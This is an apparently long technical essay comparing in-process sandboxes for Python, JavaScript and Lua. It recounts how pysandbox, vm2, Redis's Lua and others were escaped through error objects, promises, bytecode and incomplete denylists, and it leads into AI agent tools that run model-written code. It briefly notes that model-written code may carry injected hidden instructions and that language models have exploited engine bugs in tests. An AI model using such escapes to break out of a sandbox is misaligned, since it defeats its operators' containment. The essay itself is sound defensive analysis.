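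Stinner considered this flaw proof that nobody could put a sandbox inside CPython. That overstates the case, since pysandbox version 1.5.1 closed the hole, though Stinner thought it unacceptable to remove source lines from Python's error messages. Still, removing the function that opens files achieves little if an unrelated function can open them indirectly, and a reviewer who checked only the functions that deal with files would have missed this flaw. The sandbox relied on more than 126,000 lines of C, so the reviewer would have had no short list of other places to check.

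### The cost of the protections

Stinner's second complaint, that the repairs had made pysandbox unusable, stems partly from the first break. Stinner had wanted to replace the vulnerable table of built-ins with a specially protected one, but this did not work because CPython's C code read the table directly for speed and assumed it was an ordinary dictionary. The ban on altering dictionaries therefore also covered scripts' own harmless ones.

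Users could not turn off a protection that got in their way, because the sandbox was secure only with all of them on. The host also could not pass arbitrary objects to a script, although the purpose of the project had been to control access to objects. Stinner began a new version that ran the script in a separate process. This made it easier to limit memory and enforce a timeout, and kept a crash from taking down the whole application. But the new version had to convert every shared object into a stream of data, and debugging got harder because error reports no longer worked well.

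Nick Coghlan, another Python developer, told Stinner that the standard advice had for some time been to use a separate process and the operating system's own sandboxing. Coghlan said those were the only mechanisms he trusted even remotely, and warned that even Lua, with a much smaller attack surface, was hard to secure inside a process. He conceded that operating system sandboxes are not portable between systems. Van Rossum replied in Stinner's thread that he did not believe in portable security anyway.

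Josiah Carlson agreed that pysandbox was broken but blamed its design. In a message to Stinner, he recommended first deciding what to allow and exposing only that, and predicted that anyone who did so would more or less end up writing a new Python interpreter. Coghlan, one of the original doubters, applauded Stinner for publishing the failure. The *pysandbox* repository now carries the warning "BROKEN BY DESIGN".

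### Jon Ribbens's attempt in 2016

In April 2016, Ribbens asked the Python developers to break another sandbox, which parsed each script into a syntax tree and rejected any script that used a name beginning with an underscore (*Challenge*, 2016). Python programmers mark private names with a leading underscore, and many of the language's introspection features have such names. Ribbens wanted to know whether the approach was "basically sound" or "fundamentally unworkable".

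Somebody found the first hole in less than an hour, according to Stinner. A permitted function for running code could restore the full set of built-ins. A few hours later somebody found a second hole, in a feature new in Python 3.5 that exposed call frames under a name without a leading underscore. Ribbens, who had never used Python 3.5, fixed both and argued that they showed little about the method, since the first was a simple mistake and the second came from a new version of the language. Nikolaus Rath thought the second suggested that new versions would keep breaking the sandbox.

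One exchange in the thread clarifies what a small language has to guarantee. Stinner counted 20,156 lines of C behind Python's text strings alone and asked whether Ribbens had reviewed them all. Steven D'Aprano replied that the number of lines didn't matter. Strings have 44 ordinary methods, and if a method can return only a string, a script cannot get anything else out of it, whatever the C code does internally. D'Aprano is right about logic escapes, for which a reviewer needs to know only what each operation returns, but Stinner is right about memory-safety escapes, because a bug anywhere in those lines could corrupt memory. Ribbens had tried the example programs that Python's developers keep for crashing the interpreter, and none of them worked from inside the sandbox, but within hours Serhiy Storchaka posted a new one that did.

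Ribbens also let scripts import about two dozen library modules, after Paul Moore objected that they could not import even the math module. Chris Angelico noticed that one module shared its settings with the host, so a script could change how the host did arithmetic. Then Stinner escaped the sandbox and wrote a file to disk. The checker restricted the script but not the library modules, and one of them would perform a forbidden lookup for the script. Stinner (2016) added in *Challenge* that a script could also get around the checks if it obtained an object's internal table of attributes by any other means. Ribbens cut the list of modules to four, by Angelico's count, and regretted allowing imports at all.

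Ribbens could fairly say that after the first two repairs, nobody had broken his original version, which did not allow imports. A very small subset of Python may be defensible. But a few days on a mailing list is a weak test. Maciej Fijalkowski, who develops the alternative Python interpreter PyPy, pointed out that a sandbox has to withstand people who will spend more than five minutes on it. Isaac Morland wanted a formal proof. Ribbens thought that was unreasonable because almost no software has one, and asked why the doubters had not switched off JavaScript in their browsers.

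Angelico answered that the consequences differ. If a Python host runs a script in its own interpreter, one slip can expose everything in the host, whereas if it embeds a separate language such as Lua, a slip exposes only what that slip gives away. The benefit depends on keeping the embedded language away from the host's objects. Ribbens had once embedded JavaScript in a Python program but let it use Python objects directly, and found that this was no safer. Ribbens never promoted the 2016 sandbox as a product; it was named "unsafe" and came with instructions not to use it for any real purpose.

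### RestrictedPython and PyPy

Ribbens had believed that nobody had tried checking the syntax tree before. Stinner pointed to RestrictedPython, which had a similar design. He had described it in 2010 as using only allowlists. Ribbens could find nobody who considered RestrictedPython a failure, but Stinner suspected that nobody had seriously audited it.

Later advisories partly support both views. RestrictedPython has outlived pysandbox by more than a decade, and its maintainers were still changing its rules in 2026. They have also had to fix the leak through error objects in 2024, the exposure to an interpreter bug in 2025 and the overlooked kind of argument in 2026. The 2024 leak let a script use error reporting to obtain something the sandbox had hidden, the same kind of flaw that had helped end pysandbox eleven years earlier. RestrictedPython has lasted because it uses an allowlist, is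 actively maintained and has the host application supply its own access policy, but it is still not safe as the only barrier against an attacker. Hugging Face's agent library, smolagents, has since adopted the idea of interpreting a script's syntax tree under restrictions.

Fijalkowski instead recommended a special version of the PyPy interpreter that runs as a separate process and lets a script use the Python language freely. Whenever the script tries to read a file or use the network, the interpreter sends a request through a pipe to a trusted outer program instead of performing the operation. The outer program can allow the request, refuse it, or return invented data, such as the contents of an imaginary file. A script that finds the interpreter's frames can't use them to reach the host's objects, because those objects are in another process.

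PyPy's interpreter is written in a restricted form of Python that its build tools translate into C, so the tools can replace the outside calls systematically. Fijalkowski estimated that a couple of pages of code needed review. Stinner (2012), in *Sandboxing Python*, agreed that the design looked better but noted that some people who needed security were still using CPython. Stinner later worried that the design had only moved the difficulty into writing the outer program's policy. Coghlan, in *Reviving restricted mode?* (2014), replied that operating-system sandboxes that deny everything by default also require the user to grant access selectively. The design relies on the translation having replaced every outside call and on the interpreter having no bug that lets a script make one directly. Because it is portable, it does not rely on the kernel to refuse forbidden requests, as seccomp does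 on Linux.

### Python's security model

According to the security model in Python Security, Python does not separate privileges internally, and an attacker who can run arbitrary Python code "basically gets a full access to the system". Anyone who needs a barrier should therefore put the whole interpreter inside a sandbox. The model doesn't mention subinterpreters (several interpreters within one process) or audit hooks (which notify a program when the interpreter performs certain sensitive operations), so it makes no exception for either. Christian Heimes had wondered in Stinner's 2013 thread whether subinterpreters with fewer built-ins could provide isolation. But subinterpreters share a process, so the kernel gives them all the same permissions, whatever they separate inside Python.

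This policy also affects who repairs an escape. When somebody reported that Python's function for looking up attributes can run arbitrary code, the developers closed the report as "not a bug", because the function does so by design. They also do not check compiled Python code for safety, reasoning that anyone able to supply it could already import and run whatever they liked. Sandbox maintainers therefore cannot expect the developers to treat a new escape as a flaw in Python, and have to find and block each one themselves.

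## JavaScript: isolation by wrapping objects

Python's developers tell anyone who needs a barrier to build it outside the interpreter. That advice is harder to follow in JavaScript, because people have used the language to run strangers' code from the start. A browser runs scripts from every site its user visits and protects the computer by confining each page. But that confinement doesn't help a page that runs somebody else's code inside itself, such as an advertisement or a plug-in for a drawing program. Servers have the same problem. Node.js, the most widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser, often runs small scripts that customers write to automate tasks. In each case the script needs to use the host's objects, which is easiest and fastest when both run in one process.

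### Node's vm module

Node's vm module runs code in a separate context of V8, Node's JavaScript engine. Each context has its own global variables and its own copies of the built-in objects, so a script in a new context cannot use the host's variables by name. Node.js' *VM (executing JavaScript)* says that the module "is not a security mechanism" and not to use it for untrusted code. An older edition, Node.js' *VM (Executing JavaScript)*, explains that it uses "sandbox" to mean only a separate context, with no guarantee of security.

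The separation fails as soon as the host shares an object with the script. Every JavaScript object keeps a link to the built-in objects of the context that created it, so even in a new context with its own starting objects, a script given a single host object can follow that link to everything else in the host.

### AngularJS and Figma

AngularJS, Google's framework for building web pages, had its own small sandbox. Page authors wrote short expressions inside templates, and AngularJS evaluated them under rules that blocked access to the page's global objects. Its developers meant the rules to encourage tidy code, but some sites relied on them for security while letting visitors put text into templates. Researchers escaped the sandbox in one version after another. In 2016 the developers removed it from version 1.6, arguing that it gave a false sense of security, and told sites to keep visitors'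 text out of templates.

Figma, a design tool that runs in the browser, replaced its plug-in sandbox with a stronger one. In 2019 it began to accept plug-ins from outside developers and ran them with the Realms shim, a library that gives a plug-in its own global objects within the browser's ordinary JavaScript engine. Figma's *An update on plugin security* (2019) explains that the library was attractive because plug-ins ran at full speed and their developers could use the browser's own debugger. On 14 September somebody published a vulnerability in the library, and others were reported privately within days. In flaws of this kind, the library treated an object from outside the sandbox as one from inside, or the reverse. Agoric, the company behind the library (and later behind Hardened JavaScript, a successor to Caja), fixed the first flaw the same day. Figma audited the published plug-ins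 and found no evidence that any had exploited the flaws.

Figma changed its sandbox anyway, and by 25 September it was running plug-ins in QuickJS, a JavaScript interpreter written in C, which it had compiled to WebAssembly. QuickJS represents objects so differently from the browser's engine that neither engine can treat the other's objects as its own. Figma had already considered this option in *How to build a plugin system on the web*, its original account of the design. The switch took under two weeks because Figma had built its plug-in system to work with either sandbox. Some plug-ins ran more slowly afterwards, but Figma accepted that for an approach it considered "intrinsically more secure".

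Not every separate interpreter gives this protection. Borkent, who created the Clojure interpreter SCI, warns in *SCI sandboxing on JS host considered unsafe* that SCI cannot contain scripts when it runs on JavaScript, because the scripts can use the underlying JavaScript values.

### How vm2 wraps objects

vm2 keeps the engine and objects that Figma gave up, and tries to control everything that passes between script and host. Patrik Simek started it in about 2014 to run untrusted code in Node without losing the speed of a single process.

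A script in vm2 runs in its own context, created with Node's vm module, and proxies separate that context from the host. A proxy is a JavaScript object that stands in for another one. Whenever code reads, changes or calls the proxy, a function written by the proxy's author decides what happens. For example, if the host gives a script a customer's record, the script receives a proxy for the record. When the script reads the customer's address, vm2 fetches the real address object and returns a proxy for that too. The host likewise accesses the script's objects only through proxies. Numbers and text cross unwrapped because they carry no references to other objects.

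cmdresearch's *JS Sandbox Fundamentals* describes further precautions. The proxies withhold the few built-in functions that can turn text into new code. vm2 also saves its own copies of the standard functions it depends on before any script runs, so that a script cannot replace them, as one attacker did with safelite's built-ins. But this precaution has to cover every use. releasealert.dev's *CVE History*, a list of vm2's published vulnerabilities, includes an escape fixed in version 3.9.10 that came from a single unsafe lookup of a standard function in vm2's own code.

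A script can escape through any host object that reaches it unwrapped, because the object links to the host's built-in objects. Through that link, the script can create code that runs as part of the host, with access to every file and command that the Node process may use. Even an object that contains nothing secret, such as an error about a badly formed number, is enough, because it was created in the host.

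Proxies alone can't guarantee this. They intercept what a script does in JavaScript, but cmdresearch points out that V8's internal operations use the real objects and bypass the proxies. For example, V8 creates an error when an operation fails, and it delivers the results of promises, which are objects that stand for values not yet available. vm2 has to handle each of these cases separately. It rewrites every script before running it, adding a check wherever the script catches an error. The check wraps any host error before the script sees it. vm2 also replaces the standard promises with a version that cleans their results. Nothing in the design alerts vm2's developers to a case they have missed, so they learn of it when somebody reports an escape.

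### Discontinuation and return

In April 2023, vm2 fixed three critical escapes. All three involved host errors, or objects attached to them, that vm2 had failed to clean. Snyk, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, lists the release dates of the fixed versions as 6, 11 and 17 April. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in vm2 Library* (2023), a government alert about the first escape, warned that attackers could run code on the host machine. Ten days later, CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerabilities in vm2 Library* (2023) gave the same warning about the other two.

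In July 2023, Simek ended the project. The farewell letter describes "an escape so complicated that fixing it seems impossible" and blames the growing complexity of Node. It adds that the problem went beyond one flaw, since recent reports had shown that the project could not continue in its existing form. Until then, vm2's guide had called the library immune to all known methods of attack, although further down it listed known ways around the sandbox. The project ended with two critical escapes unfixed, one involving promises and the other a Node feature for displaying objects.

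Development resumed, and version 3.10.0, released on 24 October 2025, included a fix for the promise escape. The fix was insufficient, and version 3.10.5 fixed the same flaw again. Semgrep's *New Sandbox Escape Affecting Popular nodejs Sandbox library vm2* (2026) reported another critical promise flaw, CVE-2026-22709, on 27 January. vm2 cleaned the results of its own promises but not those of the ordinary promises that some functions returned, which let a script run code on the host. Version 3.10.2 closed that escape, but according to releasealert.dev, its fix missed a related path through which a script could crash the host process. That path stayed open until version 3.11.0.

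So Simek was wrong that the escape could not be fixed, but right about the wider problem, because people kept finding new escapes after individual ones were repaired.

### New engine features

vm2 also has to keep up with V8. CVE-2026-26956, a critical escape published in May 2026, arose because a new feature allowed WebAssembly code to catch JavaScript errors. vm2 adds its checks to JavaScript source, so an error caught in WebAssembly never met one.

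vm2 now removes that feature inside the sandbox. Sources disagree about which versions the flaw affected. OSV's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) describes it in version 3.10.4, while releasealert.dev lists every version before 3.10.5. Both OSV and GitLab's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) limit it to Node 25 in their titles. The practical advice is the same, since all of them give 3.10.5 as the repaired version.

Another WebAssembly feature led to the escape in OSV's *CVE-2026-47210* (2026), published in June. Node 26 turned that feature on by default, and vm2 responded by removing it from the sandbox. A later entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* reports that a different WebAssembly function bypassed the fix.

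Unlike RestrictedPython, vm2 gives scripts most of what the engine provides, so they can use a new feature until somebody notices that it is dangerous.

### The advisories of 2026

The largest group of advisories came in the spring. vm2's *Changelog* lists 13 that version 3.11.0 closed, and the public records followed in May. OSV's *CVE-2026-44005* (2026) describes one of the worst, which let a script alter the basic built-in objects that all the host's code relies on. That flaw had existed since version 3.9.6, so the 2023 repairs had missed it. OSV's *CVE-2026-26332* (2026) covers an escape through a recently added type of error. Others among the 13 had smaller consequences, such as crashing the host or revealing where its files were stored. In one, vm2 checked the location of a link but Node loaded whatever the link pointed to, so a script could load code from outside its permitted folder.

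Version 3.11.2 of vm2 closed three more advisories, all for flaws in the repairs made in version 3.11.0. In two cases, code added by the repairs had opened an escape. In the third, the repair stopped a script from naming one of vm2's internal objects but not from looking it up in other ways. Version 3.11.4 then closed ten advisories, and two of its fixes replaced ones made earlier in the year.

The same thing happened with an error's "cause", a property that can hold another object. According to vm2's security notes, the library cleaned this property, but a reporter found that it did not and that a script could use the gap to run commands on the host. GitLab lists at least two later advisories for ways around the repair. Another reporter complained that four earlier reports had used the same underlying ability and that the maintainers had never removed it. An attacker can reuse such an ability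 if a repair blocks only the last step of an attack.

vm2's maintainers have tried to work more systematically. By version 3.11.4, their notes listed 35 categories of attack and 13 rules that every defence must preserve. One rule forbids any object visible to the script from leading to the host's built-in objects without a proxy in between. The rule resembles what Politz and colleagues proved about ADsafe, but vm2 has no such proof and relies on programmers to apply the rules and on tests for known attacks. The repository now also contains instructions for an AI coding agent that repairs reported escapes, telling it to reread the whole catalogue of attacks first.

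The table groups vm2's publicly listed vulnerabilities by the year in their CVE numbers to show how the number of reports has changed. The first 41 come from releasealert.dev's list, which runs to June 2026, and the other 25 appear only in Kodem's *vm2 vulnerabilities*.

| Year in the CVE number | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 |
| 2021 | 2 |
| 2022 | 2 |
| 2023 | 7 |
| 2024 and 2025 | 0 |
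| 2026 | at least 54 |

The zeros don't mean that vm2 was safe in those years, because the project was dormant for most of them and two published escapes had no fix. pysandbox had a similarly quiet period before its last challenge.

The total for 2026 depends on how many people were looking and how they divided their findings into reports, so it does not mean that the library suddenly got much worse. The lists rate 34 of the 54 as critical, but about half of Kodem's 25 affect only hosts that let scripts load additional modules or files, which the default sandbox does not allow. Reports continued into the autumn. Snyk's *Remote Code Execution (RCE) Affecting vm2 package, versions <3.11.7* (2026) dates one critical flaw to 24 August, and OffSeq's *vm2 before 3.12.2 contains an authorization bypass in the NodeVM external-module resolver* (2026) describes another on 27 September.

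There is less evidence of harm. CVEfeed's *Product Detail*, which also counts 41 vulnerabilities up to June, shows none of them on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. That is mildly reassuring, but the list includes only confirmed attacks, and a break-in through a script that a company chose to run may be hard to recognise. The same page counts 56 public exploits or demonstrations, so an attacker who finds an old version of vm2 in use doesn't have to discover a new flaw.

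### Modules and borrowed authority

Many of the flaws in module loading come from a denylist. vm2 has a mode called NodeVM in which scripts can load Node's own modules, and a host can permit all of them with one setting. Version 3.11.0 introduced a denylist of eight modules considered too dangerous to allow. Version 3.11.4 added five more and extended the rule to related names, after a report that scripts could use a module missing from the list to run code on the host. The maintainers did not block the module meant for running operating system commands until version 3.12.1. They had documented the permit-everything setting as unsuitable for untrusted code, so the fault was partly the host's, but the omission shows how easily a denylist can leave out even an obvious item.

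Wrapping a module doesn't limit what its functions do. A proxy can stop a script from changing a module, but when the script calls one of the module's functions, that function runs with all the host's permissions. Four of the modules blocked in version 3.11.4 report on the whole Node process. A script could use them to read the host's data, including login tokens in its web traffic, even though every object it received was properly wrapped. This illustrates Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority. The host's developers have to know what each module can do before permitting it.

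### When vm2 may still be reasonable

The maintainers of vm2 no longer promise immunity, and their current guide warns that "New bypasses will likely be discovered in the future" and that vm2 should not be the only line of defence. They say the library may still suit cases where the host needs to share objects closely with scripts and get answers immediately, which is slow and awkward across separate processes, and cases where the code comes from fairly trusted people, such as those approved to write a company's internal plug-ins. They also expect operators to add other protections, such as limits on file and network access, and to install security updates promptly.

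This argument is reasonable for plug-ins written by identifiable people who could lose their jobs for writing malicious code. It is weak for code written by a model, which may have read a supplier's hidden instructions. The maintainers strongly recommend stronger isolation for code from completely untrusted sources, and the spreadsheet assistant's scripts belong in that category. vm2 also doesn't fully protect against honest mistakes. Its time limit covers only code that runs without waiting for anything, and has no effect in NodeVM, so a script with an endless loop can stall the server.

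### V8 isolates

V8 offers a stronger boundary than a context, called an isolate. This is a separate instance of the engine with its own heap, the region of memory that holds its objects. Contexts can share a heap, so an object from one can end up in another. An isolate cannot hold an ordinary reference to an object in a different isolate, so the host and the script exchange copies, or special handles that the host creates deliberately. Forgetting to wrap a host error therefore doesn't expose the original error object to the script.

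The library isolated-vm makes isolates available to Node programs. Simek recommended it in 2023 as a replacement for vm2, and vm2's current guide describes it as fast. It leaves fewer things for the designer to get right, but a developer can still expose the host's objects by mistake. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Isolated-Vm package* includes a 2021 warning that the library's handles could expose more of a host object than a developer might expect, and with it the main program's permissions. A 2022 advisory covers hosts that accept compiled code from an untrusted source, which could let an attacker run code in the Node process. The list has nothing later than 2022, which compares well with vm2's record but may also reflect how few people have looked for flaws.

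Isolates separate JavaScript objects but, like Python's subinterpreters, they share a process and its permissions. They also share a copy of V8, which is written in C++, so a memory-safety bug there can expose the host and the other isolates. Recent language models have exploited such bugs in JavaScript engines during tests. Shared memory also makes possible attacks such as Spectre, which infer the contents of memory from processor timing. Updating V8 promptly is therefore very important, but according to vm2's guide, isolated-vm is in maintenance mode and requires its users to update V8 themselves.

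Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' JavaScript on Cloudflare's machines, puts many customers' isolates in one process because an isolate starts faster and uses less memory than a separate process or container. To run strangers' code this way, Cloudflare adds other protections to the isolates. It uses the Linux kernel to restrict the process as a whole, and it can move a customer's code into a separate process if the code behaves suspiciously.

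## Lua: a small language embedded in larger programs

Python and JavaScript are large languages with large interpreters, which might explain why sandboxes inside them fail. This explanation can be tested against Lua, which de Figueiredo and Ierusalimschy (2009) describe in *Lua* as a very small language. They created it with Waldemar Celes in 1993, and programs such as the game World of Warcraft and Adobe's photo software Lightroom use it for scripting. During the arguments over Python sandboxes, Coghlan warned that even Lua was hard to secure inside a process, while Angelico recommended embedding it, and both were partly right.

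### Choosing what a script can name

Lua is a library written in C that runs inside a host program. The host starts the interpreter, gives it scripts, and can add its own C functions for those scripts to call. The *Lua 5.5 Reference Manual* (Ierusalimschy, de Figueiredo and Celes) explains that scripts get none of the ten standard libraries unless the host loads them. Most of the functions that open files or run commands are in two of those libraries, so a host can withhold these functions by leaving both libraries out.

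The host can also choose a separate set of names for each script. Whenever a script uses a global name, Lua looks it up in a table called the script's environment, and the host can supply any table it likes. Suppose the spreadsheet assistant asked its model for Lua instead of Python. The host could prepare the script like this:

```lua
local allowed = { rows = copy_of_rows, print = show_answer }
local script = load(source, "customer script", "t", allowed)
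```

Here `source` is the text that the model wrote. The environment is an allowlist of two global names, one for a copy of the spreadsheet's rows and one for a function that displays an answer. Any other global name gives the script an empty value. The `"t"` makes Lua accept only source text.

Lmod, a tool that sets up software for users of shared computers, limits its scripts to an allowlist of a few standard functions and some of its own. One of Lmod's own functions changes environment variables, because that is what the scripts are for, and putting it on an allowlist doesn't make it harmless.

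A short list of names would achieve little if every object on it led to others, as objects in Python do. A Lua function has no properties for a script to read, and most of Lua's introspection is in one library, debug, which can inspect the call stack and the variables inside functions. The *Lua 5.2 Reference Manual* warns that this library can "compromise otherwise secure code", since it breaks assumptions such as the privacy of a function's local variables. Tav needed a patch to the Python interpreter to hide variables inside functions, but a Lua host can hide them by leaving out the debug library. This also stops scripts from following the call stack to the host's variables, as scripts did in pysandbox.

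Errors are also less of a problem in Lua. Attackers escaped from pysandbox and vm2 through objects attached to errors, but Lua's own error messages are text, which holds no references to anything. The host's functions can raise errors that contain other objects, so a careless host could still recreate the problem.

Once the host has loaded Lua's string library, a script can call the library's functions through any string, even if the host hasn't listed them in the script's environment. Most of these functions are harmless, but Ierusalimschy and colleagues warn that a single call to `string.rep`, which repeats a string, can easily exhaust a machine's memory.

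### Precompiled bytecode

Before Lua runs a script, it translates the source into bytecode, a compact set of instructions for the interpreter. It can also load precompiled bytecode. Lua's compiler produces only instructions that follow the language's rules, but an attacker can write bytecode by hand that breaks them. The interpreter does not check that certain instructions receive values of the right type, so malicious bytecode can exploit it by supplying values of the wrong type.

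The documentation of *lbcv*, an independent bytecode checker for Lua 5.2, distinguishes malicious bytecode from ordinary dangerous scripts. Malicious bytecode exploits assumptions that the interpreter doesn't check. A command to delete every file doesn't count, because it is valid Lua and works only if the host has exposed the function for running commands. The host can prevent the deletion by leaving that function out of the script's environment, but this doesn't protect the interpreter from malicious bytecode.

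Lua used to include a bytecode verifier. In March 2009, after Peter Cawley and others found several ways to exploit it, de Figueiredo wrote that the team was considering dropping the verifier in version 5.2. Roberts (2009) quotes the message and supports the idea in *future of bytecode verifier*. The following January, a programmer trying a preview of 5.2 noticed that the verifier seemed to be gone and asked whether hosts could supply their own. Ierusalimschy (2010) replied that Lua had no interface for this, but that hosts could refuse binary code through a new option. The `"t"` in the example uses that option.

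By default, Lua still accepts both source text and bytecode. The current manual warns that malicious bytecode "can crash the interpreter", which understates the danger. Roblox, a games platform, runs scripts written by its users but reserves some functions for its own scripts, including one that sends web requests from its servers. Roblox's *Bye Bye Bytecode* (2012) explains that an attacker could use bytecode to gain access to those functions. The company called bytecode loading "impossible to sandbox" and removed it. The removal broke at most a couple of hundred games, on a platform with tens of millions of user scripts.

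A better verifier would be difficult to build. In *Observations from a bytecode validation feasibility experiment*, a programmer posting as "nobody" (2026) tried to write one for Lua 5.4 and concluded that a complete version would probably be at least as big as the interpreter's main loop. De Figueiredo replied that the task was impossible and cited Turing's result on the halting problem, but that result rules out only a perfect verifier. Ierusalimschy wrote in the same thread that some of the missing type checks would add little overhead at run time, but that the team had removed the extra checks because no one was interested in validation.

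There is a good argument for leaving bytecode checks out of the interpreter. In an online discussion with JonChesterfield and pansa2, haberman points out that they would affect every user, including those who load only bytecode they trust. But without these checks, a host is safe only if its developers know to switch bytecode off. In the same discussion, pansa2 was amazed that the game Factorio would load untrusted bytecode.

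### Redis: an exposed library

Redis is a database that keeps its data in memory. Clients can send it Lua scripts, which run inside the server, and Redis limits the libraries those scripts can use. In February 2022, that limit failed on Debian and related versions of Linux, although Redis's developers had not changed it.

A flaw in Debian's version of Redis let anyone who could send scripts to the database run any code on the server. Debian's *CVE-2022-0543* attributes the flaw to "a packaging issue". Redis's developers build Lua into the server, but Debian supplies it as a separate library, as Wiz's *CVE-2022-0543* explains. Debian's start-up code for Redis therefore opened Lua's module-loading library, which Redis's own version leaves closed, and used it to load several others. According to *An unexpected Redis sandbox escape affecting only Debian, Ubuntu, and other derivatives*, this gave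 scripts three new names. Debian's code removed two of them, but the third left the module-loading library exposed. The *Lua 5.4 Reference Manual* describes one function in that library as "inherently insecure".

Redis's developers had used an allowlist for libraries. Debian's packagers replaced part of it with a denylist when they opened a dangerous library and then deleted two names but missed a third. The flaw is therefore weak evidence about Lua itself, but it shows that a sandbox can depend on people who may not realise they are maintaining one. Packagers adapt many programs and may regard a change in how a library loads as routine. The repair kept the denylist and added the third name to it.

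Ubuntu's *CVE-2022-0543* (2022), published on 18 February, credits Reginaldo Silva with discovering the flaw and gives it the maximum severity score of 10.0. GCVE (2022), a vulnerability database, shows that by 28 March the US government had confirmed that attackers were using it. None of vm2's vulnerabilities appeared on the equivalent list of exploited flaws, so a small language did not guarantee a better outcome. However, attackers may have had more reason to look for Redis servers.

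### Redis: a bug in the interpreter

In October 2025, Redis disclosed CVE-2025-49844, a flaw unrelated to the choice of libraries. It is a use-after-free bug, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. An attacker could send a malicious script to escape from Lua and run any code that the Redis process had permission to run. *RediShell*, a report by Wiz, whose researchers found the bug, traces it to the Lua interpreter and estimates that it had been in Redis for about 13 years.

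The Redis bug is relevant to the exchange between D'Aprano and Stinner over the C code behind Python's text strings. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Redis Lua Use-After-Free Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) locates the flaw in the interpreter's handling of certain string values. Lua has few types and few ways to get from one to another, which fits D'Aprano's argument about logic escapes, but the flaw was in the kind of code that worried Stinner.

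Redis's own notice, *Security Advisory* (Lakhani, 2025), gives a severity score of 10.0, while *redis* (Schaumann, 2025) gives 9.9 and Zero Day Initiative gives 9.8. The more important disagreement is about whether an attacker has to log in first. Lakhani says the attacker does, while Zero Day Initiative says no authentication is required. The difference probably comes down to how owners set up their servers. Wiz found about 330,000 Redis servers exposed to the internet, and about 60,000 of all the Redis servers it surveyed had no authentication configured. By default, the official Redis container doesn't ask for a password, and scripting is on.

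Wiz's researchers reported the bug through Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, on 16 May 2025. Redis published its fix on 3 October, 140 days later:

| Edition of Redis | First fixed versions |
|---|---|
| Open-source and community | 8.2.2, 8.0.4, 7.4.6 and 7.2.11 |
| Stack | 7.4.0-v7 and 7.2.0-v19 |
| Commercial software | 7.22.2-20, 7.8.6-207, 7.4.6-272, 7.2.4-138 and 6.4.2-131 |

Redis had to correct its notice twice because it had named the wrong fixed version for one commercial release. Customers who had followed the first notice for that release had to upgrade again. Lakhani said Redis had seen no evidence of attacks on its cloud service or in customers' reports. Lakhani also advised server owners to let only trusted users run scripts, which limits who can attack the interpreter but doesn't change the interpreter itself.

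Valkey, a database built from Redis's code, had the same bug, and its developers released their own patch the same day. NVD's *CVE-2026-23631* describes another flaw, found in every version of the Redis server with Lua scripting, that a logged-in attacker could exploit through the process that copies data between servers. *CVE-2026-23631 valkey* (Javorsky, May 2026) records the flaw in Valkey too, as another use-after-free in Lua scripting that lets an attacker run code.

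A Valkey flaw from February 2026 had a different cause. Valkey's own code put the text of script errors into its replies without safely handling a special character, so a malicious user could corrupt the data that other users on the same connection received. The error text could not give a script access to any of the host's objects. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67733* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 8.5. Nguyen (2026), in *Security Advisory*, lists it among several flaws affecting all earlier versions of Valkey.

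Lua's small size mainly protects against logic escapes. A host can give a script very few objects, and those objects lead to few others, so a reviewer has a realistic chance of checking them all. But the reviewer has to check the version that people install, as Debian's users discovered. Lua's size protects less against memory-safety bugs. One such bug exposed Redis, and nobody reported it for 13 years.

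### Luau

Roblox went on to develop Luau, its own version of Lua, for a platform where some users write deliberately malicious scripts. According to the documentation of Luau, its developers removed or restricted the following:

| Part of Lua | Change in Luau | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| File and module-loading libraries | Removed | They can read files, start programs or load native code |
| Operating system library | Only four clock and date functions remain | Others can run commands or read files and settings |
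| Debug library | Only two functions remain, both for reporting on running code | Many of the others break isolation or memory safety |
| Bytecode | Scripts cannot load or produce it | The interpreter trusts it |
| Garbage collector, which frees unused memory | Scripts can only check how much memory is in use | Changing its behaviour could interfere with other code |
| Finalizers, functions that run when Lua discards an object | Scripts cannot define them | They could use a destroyed object or run with another script's identity |
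| Shared tables of standard functions | Read-only | A script could change functions that other code uses |

Making the shared tables read-only prevents one of the kinds of attack that broke safelite. But a read-only global table would also stop scripts from creating global variables, so Roblox gives each script its own global table, which falls back to the protected one for any name it doesn't contain.

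Several of Luau's changes restrict scripts in ways an environment can't, because they limit what scripts can do to the interpreter's memory. The 2025 attack on Redis involved manipulating the garbage collector, which Luau scripts have much less control over. It is unclear whether this would have stopped the attack, but it leaves attackers fewer options.

Luau's developers call the language "safe to embed", meaning that scripts get no unsafe access to the system and that the developers know of no bugs that would let a script escape. They look for memory bugs by fuzzing, which means running the software on huge numbers of generated inputs. They acknowledge that nobody has formally proved the sandbox secure, since Luau is written in C++ and the compiler or standard library could contain a flaw. They thought a safer language such as Rust would make it hard to reach the speed they need. Their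 promise is limited because developers can be unaware of a bug for years. For 13 years, Redis's server had a bug that could let a script escape, and its developers didn't know about it for most of that time.

Compatibility also limited what Roblox could remove. Luau keeps two functions that let a script change the global names visible to other running scripts. Luau's developers would prefer to disable both, but Roblox's users depend on them. For guaranteed isolation, the developers recommend running trusted and untrusted code in separate instances of the interpreter. Like V8's isolates, those instances can still run in the same process, which exposes them to the same memory bugs.

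Luau's developers leave the rest to the host, which has to make sure that any functions it adds are safe and that any bytecode it loads came from Luau's compiler. The host can interrupt a script at the next function call or loop iteration, and Roblox uses this to stop scripts in its development tool after ten seconds by default. But, as in pysandbox and vm2, the interruption has to wait for any long calculation in C to finish. Luau has no memory limit unless the host sets one, so a script that uses up the memory can crash the host process.

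## Restrictions in AI agent and automation tools, 2025–2026

By 2025, Stinner's account of why pysandbox failed and Simek's announcement that he was discontinuing vm2 were both public. Some developers of tools that run model-written code still used the same methods, inspecting the source, listing permitted modules and checking values while the script ran. Two of these tools, smolagents and n8n, have public records long enough to follow in detail. Smolagents is Hugging Face's library for agents that act by writing Python, and n8n is a platform that companies use to connect their applications and automate routine work.

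### The local executor in smolagents

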